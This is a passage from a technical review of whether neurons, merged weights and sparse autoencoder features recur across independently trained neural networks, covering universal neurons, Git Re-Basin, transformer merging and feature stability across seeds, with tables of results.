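excess_i = average over m of (highest correlation with a unit of m − highest correlation with a mixture in m).

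Gurnee and colleagues call a unit universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5, although they note that no threshold has a principled justification. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 units (about 1.3%) passed. The share was also about 1.3% in Pythia-160M, a model from another family, and 4.16% in GPT-2 small. A one-to-one matching could only lower these figures. The universal units' correlations were fairly consistent across models, with the best and worst of the four comparisons differing by only 0.105 on average.

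Many universal units have a recognisable function. Some respond to a single word or part of a word, and 18 of the 26 letters each have a universal unit that responds most strongly to that letter. Others respond to a comma just before the current token, to the position in the text, or to medical writing. Universal units tend to have large weights and to be inactive most of the time. One model often has several that respond to nearly the same thing, which is another example of the split-feature problem.

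In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) used 5 million tokens to follow the universal units of five GPT-2 small models through training. The table gives the share of universal units at three points in training and for three thresholds.

| Training steps | Excess correlation above 0.4 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
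| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

Most of the agreement was present a quarter of the way through training, and more than 80% of the universal units at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. The threshold affects the share of universal units much more than training time does. Raising it by 0.1 cuts the share by about half, so a statement that 5% of units recur means little without the threshold.

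Nandan and colleagues also set the universal units to zero, which changed the models' predictions substantially, especially in the first layer. They report that zeroing all the other units had a minimal effect. That is hard to accept at face value, since it would mean that about 94% of the hidden units could be removed with almost no effect. A fairer comparison would zero the same number of non-universal units with equally large weights, because removing a unit with large weights tends to do more damage whether or not it is universal.

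The low share of universal units matters because the two-matching test relies on independent models having few units in common. An original calculation shows how few they can share. Suppose that in every block of a Llama-sized model, the gate matching and the up matching both found the same counterparts for 1.3% of the units and matched the rest at random. The rank correlation between the matchings would be about 0.013, and the p-value for one block would be about 0.09, which is not significant on its own. But Fisher's method would combine 32 such blocks into a p-value of around 10^−9, falsely indicating that the models are related. The 141 independent pairs that Zhu and colleagues tested gave nearly uniform p-values, so the share of units that both matchings find must be well below 1.3% in those models. This is plausible because a universal unit's counterpart may be in a different block,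 and because both matchings have to find the same counterpart.

### Averaging the weights of two networks

Correlations don't show whether one unit could take another's place. A more direct check is to average the weights of two networks and see whether the averaged network still works. Suppose network A has two units with weight rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), and network B has the same units in reverse order. Averaging them by index gives two identical units with the row (0.5, 0.5), which no longer distinguish between the two inputs. If B's units are first put in A's order, averaging changes nothing.

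Git Re-Basin, the method of Ainsworth and colleagues, applies this idea to whole networks. It updates the ordering of one layer at a time, as described earlier. If Pₗ is the reordering of layer l in network B and Wₗ is the matrix of weights that lead into the layer, the table of scores is

S = Wₗᴬ Pₗ₋₁ (Wₗᴮ)ᵀ + (Wₗ₊₁ᴬ)ᵀ Pₗ₊₁ Wₗ₊₁ᴮ.

The first term compares the incoming weights of every pair of units, after reordering B's previous layer by its current matching. The second does the same for the outgoing weights and the next layer. The new Pₗ is the optimal matching for S. The procedure starts from the identity map and visits the layers in random order. It takes seconds to a few minutes and may stop at a matching that is not the best overall.

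Ainsworth and colleagues then evaluate networks on the straight line between the two sets of weights. If Θᴬ is the first network, π(Θᴮ) the reordered second one and L the loss (the error that training minimises), the loss barrier is

max over λ of L((1 − λ)Θᴬ + λπ(Θᴮ)) − ½(L(Θᴬ) + L(Θᴮ)),

with λ running from 0 to 1. A barrier of zero means that no network on the line has a higher loss than the average of the two endpoints.

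Without reordering, the networks in between performed much worse than the endpoints. After reordering, the barrier was zero for simple networks trained on handwritten digits and for very wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the procedure removed 67% of the barrier. Merging also worked to some extent for networks trained on different data. Ainsworth and colleagues trained one network on 20% of the examples from the first 50 categories of CIFAR-100 and 80% of those from the other 50, and reversed the proportions for a second network. The merged network had a lower loss on the full data than either of them, though not a higher accuracy, and it did worse than averaging the two networks' predictions.

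The method fails for networks of ordinary width and for networks early in training. *Mode Combinability* (2023) notes that the original results held only for networks with layer normalisation that were 16 or 32 times wider than usual, and that Jordan and colleagues later extended them to other kinds of normalisation. A failure is hard to interpret because the procedure may have missed a better ordering. Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed networks that compute a good solution but cannot be merged under any ordering, so success depends on training as well as architecture.

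A third network can be used to check the matching. If matching finds true counterparts, following a unit from network A to B, from B to C and from C back to A should lead to the same unit. *C²M³* (2024) reports that Git Re-Basin fails this check. After one trip around the three networks, A's weights were a distance of 41.07 from their starting values. Many of the pairings must therefore be wrong or arbitrary, even where the merged network performs well. The method in *C²M³* matches all the networks together, which brings the distance to zero. This makes the pairings consistent but does not prove that the paired units do the same thing.

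*Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) shows that networks can be merged without any matching if they are wide enough and a single scaling factor corrects the confidence of the merged network's predictions. Each merged layer's output is then approximately a weighted sum of the two original layers' outputs, so the merged network's predictions resemble the average of the two original networks' predictions. *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026) also studies merging as two computations that run almost independently inside one network.

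A low barrier alone is therefore weak evidence that the units correspond. It should be compared with the barrier before matching, when the units of the two independent networks are in effect paired at random. If matching lowers the barrier substantially, as it did on ImageNet, the paired units must have something in common. A barrier that is low with or without matching may only mean that the networks are wide enough to hold both sets of units side by side.

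### Merging transformers

Transformers are harder to align because reordering hidden units is only one of the changes that leave their output the same. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* reports that matching experts and then units gives low-loss paths between fine-tuned models in which a mixture of experts replaced the MLP in the first layer.

Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, allow many more changes. They rotate and rescale the residual channels, reorder the attention heads, transform the coordinates inside each head, and reorder and rescale the hidden units. They start from weight matching, then train the rotations and other continuous changes to lower the loss along the line between the two models. They adjust both models instead of only one, as earlier methods did, which lowers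 the barrier further.

For language models with 160 million weights, the barrier on Wikipedia text was close to zero. A large vision transformer stayed above 69% accuracy on ImageNet along the whole path, and models with billions of weights had small barriers. Independently trained transformers can therefore be much more compatible than they appear from their raw weights.

These results are weaker evidence about individual units. A rotation mixes all the residual channels, so a successful merge does not show that any channel in one model has a counterpart in the other. The hidden units are a better test because Li and Shen keep them in the order given by weight matching and do not mix them. Repeating the merge with the hidden units in random order and retraining the rotations would show how much matching the units contributes.

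## Sparse autoencoders trained from different random starts

Superposition is one suspected reason why so few of GPT-2's hidden units recur between seeds. Sparse autoencoders, which describe a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a long list, are meant to undo it. For an activation vector x, a sparse autoencoder computes

f = TopK(Ex + e) and x̂ = Df + d.

TopK keeps the k largest feature values and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts E, D, e and d to bring the reconstruction x̂ as close to x as possible. An older design uses ReLU instead of TopK and adds an L1 penalty, which discourages a large sum of feature values. A typical autoencoder for GPT-2 small turns each vector of 768 numbers into 16,384 feature values, of which 64 are active at a time.

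Each feature is a hidden unit with two lists of weights: a row of the encoder E, which determines when the feature is active, and a column of the decoder D, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. Reordering the features doesn't change what an autoencoder computes, so comparing two autoencoders requires matching their features first. This is easier than matching two language models, because autoencoders trained on the same model take the same channels as input in the same order, so their weights are directly comparable.

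Interpretability researchers ask whether the same features appear when an autoencoder is trained with a new seed because they would like to treat the features as an inventory of the concepts a model uses. Some hope that a complete inventory would allow safety checks, such as confirming that a model will never lie, but an inventory that changes with the seed can't be complete. Researchers also have to label the features of every new autoencoder unless they can match them to features they have already labeled.

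### How many features two runs share

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained TopK autoencoders with 32,768 features on the output of the sixth MLP layer of Pythia-160M, a small research language model. Each run used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the starting weights differed.

They solved the assignment problem twice, once for the cosines between encoder rows and once for those between decoder directions. A feature counts as shared only if both matchings give it the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7. Two runs shared 42% of their features. For Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features, the share was 30%. The share fell as the number of features or the number of active features increased, and rose with longer training. A blog post by EleutherAI, their research group, gives about 53% and also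 reports more overlap between narrower autoencoders.

The share of features without a counterpart fell slowly as more autoencoders were compared. With nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in any one still had no counterpart in the other eight. Paulo and Belrose found that a curve levelling off above zero fitted this decline much better than one falling to zero.

Requiring the encoder and decoder matchings to agree resembles the two-matching test, which compares the matchings by gate and up values. However, agreement means less for autoencoders because Paulo and Belrose start the decoder as a copy of the encoder, whereas a gated MLP's gate and up rows normally start from separate random draws. Before training, the encoder and decoder tables of cosines are therefore identical, so the matchings agree on every feature even though the autoencoders have nothing in common.

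The cosine threshold is essential because two matchings can agree on a partner whose cosine is only moderate, as Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*. The two-matching test would be useless for detecting a copied autoencoder, because even runs that began from separate random weights give a p-value far below the floor of 10^−308 if the matchings agree on just 42% of 32,768 features.

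### What a threshold of 0.7 allows

A cosine of 0.7 is far higher than random directions would produce. In 768 dimensions, the best of 32,768 random candidates would typically reach only about 0.15. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, checked this on Pythia-70M by randomly rotating one of the two sets of decoder directions, and no pair reached 0.7. They also compared the features' activation values over the test tokens and found a median correlation of 0.90 for matched features and at most 0.03 for second-best matches.

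Still, a cosine threshold of 0.7 allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees, which is a loose standard for calling two features the same. A direction that combines two perpendicular directions equally has a cosine of 0.71 with each. A feature that another run splits evenly into two perpendicular features therefore matches both. One split evenly into three matches none, because its cosine with each is only 0.58. With a threshold of 0.75, a feature split evenly in two would match neither half.

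Reporting several thresholds is safer, and *PhysSAE* (2026) does this with 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Its autoencoders, trained on networks that solve physics equations, had an average matched cosine of only about 0.35 across seeds.

### The mean correlation coefficient

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, replied that high consistency is attainable with suitable training choices. They score two sets of decoder directions, A and B, with the mean correlation coefficient:

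MCC(A, B) = (1/n) · max over M of Σ |a_i · b_j| / (‖a_i‖ ‖b_j‖).

M runs over all one-to-one matchings, the sum covers the matched pairs, and n is the number of features in the smaller set. This score is the matched similarity with the signs ignored. It comes from independent component analysis, which tries to recover hidden causes from their mixtures, such as single voices from recordings of a crowded room. Those methods cannot determine the order, scale or sign of the causes, so the score ignores all three. In simulated data, where the true causes are known, the score measures how well a method has recovered them, but between two training runs it measures only whether the runs agree.

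Ignoring the sign is questionable for autoencoders because feature values are normally zero or positive. A feature that adds v to the reconstruction therefore does the opposite of one that adds −v, yet the pair would score 1. The abbreviation MCC can also be confusing, because *Beyond SAEs* (2026) uses it for "mean coefficient correlation", which compares the values of matched features over many inputs rather than their directions.

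For TopK autoencoders with 16,384 features on Pythia-160M, Song and colleagues report a score of 0.80, which is an average cosine rather than the share of features that reappeared. In their breakdown by similarity, 13,640 of 16,383 pairs (83%) had a cosine above 0.58. That criterion is more lenient than Paulo and Belrose's, but the difference in criteria probably doesn't explain the whole gap between 83% and 42%. Song and colleagues also used half as many features, and for each type of autoencoder they chose the settings that gave the highest agreement between runs, so 0.80 is a best case.

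Common features were more consistent than rare ones, with an average cosine of 0.96 for the most frequently active group and 0.51 for the rarest. Paired features with more similar directions also tended to have more similar meanings. A language model rated the similarity of their explanations from 1 to 10, and the average rating was 8.28 for pairs with a cosine above 0.58 and 1.71 for pairs below 0.12.

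Song and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect agreement. Suppose every activation vector is an exact sum of k features, and no two different combinations of k features produce the same vector. Enough varied data then determines the features up to order and scale. Real autoencoders always leave some reconstruction error, so the theorem describes an ideal case.

In a simulation close to that ideal, with 16 true features in 8 dimensions, TopK scored 0.97 against the true features and the older ReLU design scored 0.63. By a rough calculation, 16 random directions in 8 dimensions would score about 0.6 after matching, so the ReLU score is close to chance.

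### Which training choices matter

Paulo and Belrose found the older design, ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty, more stable than TopK, while Song and colleagues found it less consistent. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, note that dead features may explain part of this disagreement. A dead feature is never active, so its direction is not expected to match anything, and including many dead features lowers the average.

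A much larger experiment supports Paulo and Belrose's findings. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and compared their features with those of other types of autoencoder. They call a feature stable if at least 95% of the other runs contain a decoder direction whose cosine similarity to the feature's own is 0.7 or more, and unstable if at most 5% do.

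| Type | Active features | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 48 | 0.882 | 56.0% | 8.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |

JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold. At nearly the same reconstruction quality, TopK is less stable than either ReLU or JumpReLU. Within TopK, allowing more active features improves reconstruction but makes the features less reproducible. Lim and colleagues saw the same effect more strongly on Pythia-70M. With 64 active features, 64% of all features were stable across three runs, compared with 56% at 128 and 3% at 256. Most features were dead at 256, but even among the live ones only about 16% were stable.

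Training on more data makes features more stable, but an autoencoder can reconstruct its inputs well before its features have settled. Ghosh and colleagues compared autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. The share of strictly matched features rose from 2% after 5 million tokens to 29% after 50 million, while reconstruction was already close to the reference at 25 million. More training doesn't remove the instability entirely, since about 8% of features in Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

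Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, penalised large weights. Among live features, the share that three runs had in common rose from under 2% to about 35%. But the penalty also left most of the features dead, with only 1,699 of 16,384 alive in one autoencoder, so the number of shared features rose only from at most about 330 to roughly 600. They suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller effective size, but they did not compare their results with an autoencoder that was small from the start. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) reports that another training method, which adjusts how often groups of features are active, also gives more consistent features than TopK.

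### What an unmatched feature can mean

A feature without a counterpart may be an artefact of one training run. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 model with random weights, which has learned nothing, the share of stable features fell sharply. Automatic explanations of features from this untrained model could still score well, so a plausible description does not prove that a feature is real. In the trained GPT-2, removing unstable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The researchers removed fewer stable features because unstable ones are active less often.

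The individual directions of the unstable features changed from run to run, but together they occupied a lower-dimensional region that recurred, so these features are not simply noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with simulated data that had 80 ordinary features and 20 confined to a single plane. The autoencoders found the 80 in nearly every run, but a given direction in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Many sets of directions describe a plane equally well, much as a rotated pair of units in an image network carries the same information as the original pair.

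Two runs may also learn different features because they split or absorb them differently. In feature splitting, a larger autoencoder often replaces one general feature with several specific ones, such as "punctuation mark" with separate features for commas and full stops. In absorption, a feature for words beginning with L may stay inactive on "lion" because a lion feature already covers it. Spare capacity can also make runs differ. When Song and colleagues gave an autoencoder 160 features to describe 80 true ones, it scored 0.95 against the truth but only 0.77 against another run, because several learned directions could stand for the same true feature.

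Some unmatched features may be real ones that the other run did not learn. Paulo and Belrose describe one that activated on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Given that description, a language model could distinguish text that activated the feature from text that didn't with 86.5% accuracy. Yet the feature had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with its partner in the other run, which responded to fragments of longer words. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* also reports that larger autoencoders learn entirely new features as well as variants of old ones, so splitting can't account for all the differences between autoencoders.

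An investigator could tell these cases apart by trying to predict the unmatched feature's values from the other autoencoder's features. If two or three features are enough, the other autoencoder has probably split the unmatched feature. If many are needed, the two runs may have divided a shared region differently. If the prediction fails but removing the unmatched feature still changes the model's output, the other run has probably missed a real feature.

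Matched features need a similar check, because features active on the same tokens can affect the model differently. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends reporting both how many pairs have a high cosine and how many pass a test on the model's output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) advises researchers to present the features as one valid decomposition among several, which seems right given so many possible explanations.

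### When the identity map regains its meaning

In ordinary autoencoders trained from different random starts, two features with the same index are no more likely to match than any other pair. Indices correspond when one autoencoder is fine-tuned from another, as with Llama 2 and its descendants, so the cosine between the old and new features at the same index shows how much fine-tuning has changed them. Dead features are a likely exception because many training recipes revive them, and a revived feature keeps its index but may point in a completely new direction.

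Wang and colleagues found a high rank correlation even between ordered autoencoders trained from different seeds. They also trained pairs from the same seed, using a different text collection for each autoencoder in a pair. For these pairs, the rank correlation was close to 1 and the matched similarity was 0.8. They suspect the scores were high partly because the later features barely moved from their shared starting weights. If so, the scores are weak evidence that the two collections contain the same features.

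This can mislead researchers who use public autoencoders. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that it had used a single seed for all of Gemma Scope, its collection of autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models. They argue that another group's success in matching features between layers of those models probably depended on the autoencoders sharing a seed.

Brzozowski and Chung found the same problem in archetypal autoencoders, which build each decoder direction as a weighted average of typical data points. The method's developers had reported unusually stable features, but every run began with the same decoder directions. Brzozowski and Chung also started ordinary TopK autoencoders from those directions. The table shows the average matched cosine between two runs.

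| Autoencoder | Decoder start | Image model (DINOv2) | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | random | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| Archetypal | shared | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| TopK | shared | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The ordinary design is more consistent than the archetypal one when runs share a start, and it also did better when both designs began from random directions. After 50 million tokens on Pythia-160M, the average cosine between a feature and its nearest neighbour in the other run was about 0.83 for TopK and 0.65 for the archetypal design. Brzozowski and Chung therefore recommend plotting similarity throughout training, because similarity between two runs shows that the data constrain the features only if the runs started apart and moved together.

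Studies that vary the seed usually keep the order of the training data fixed, including those of Paulo and Belrose, Song and colleagues, and Gerasimov and colleagues. Lim and colleagues, who also kept it fixed, acknowledge that this probably makes their runs easier to match. Autoencoders that two laboratories trained independently on the same model would probably share fewer features than the published figures suggest.
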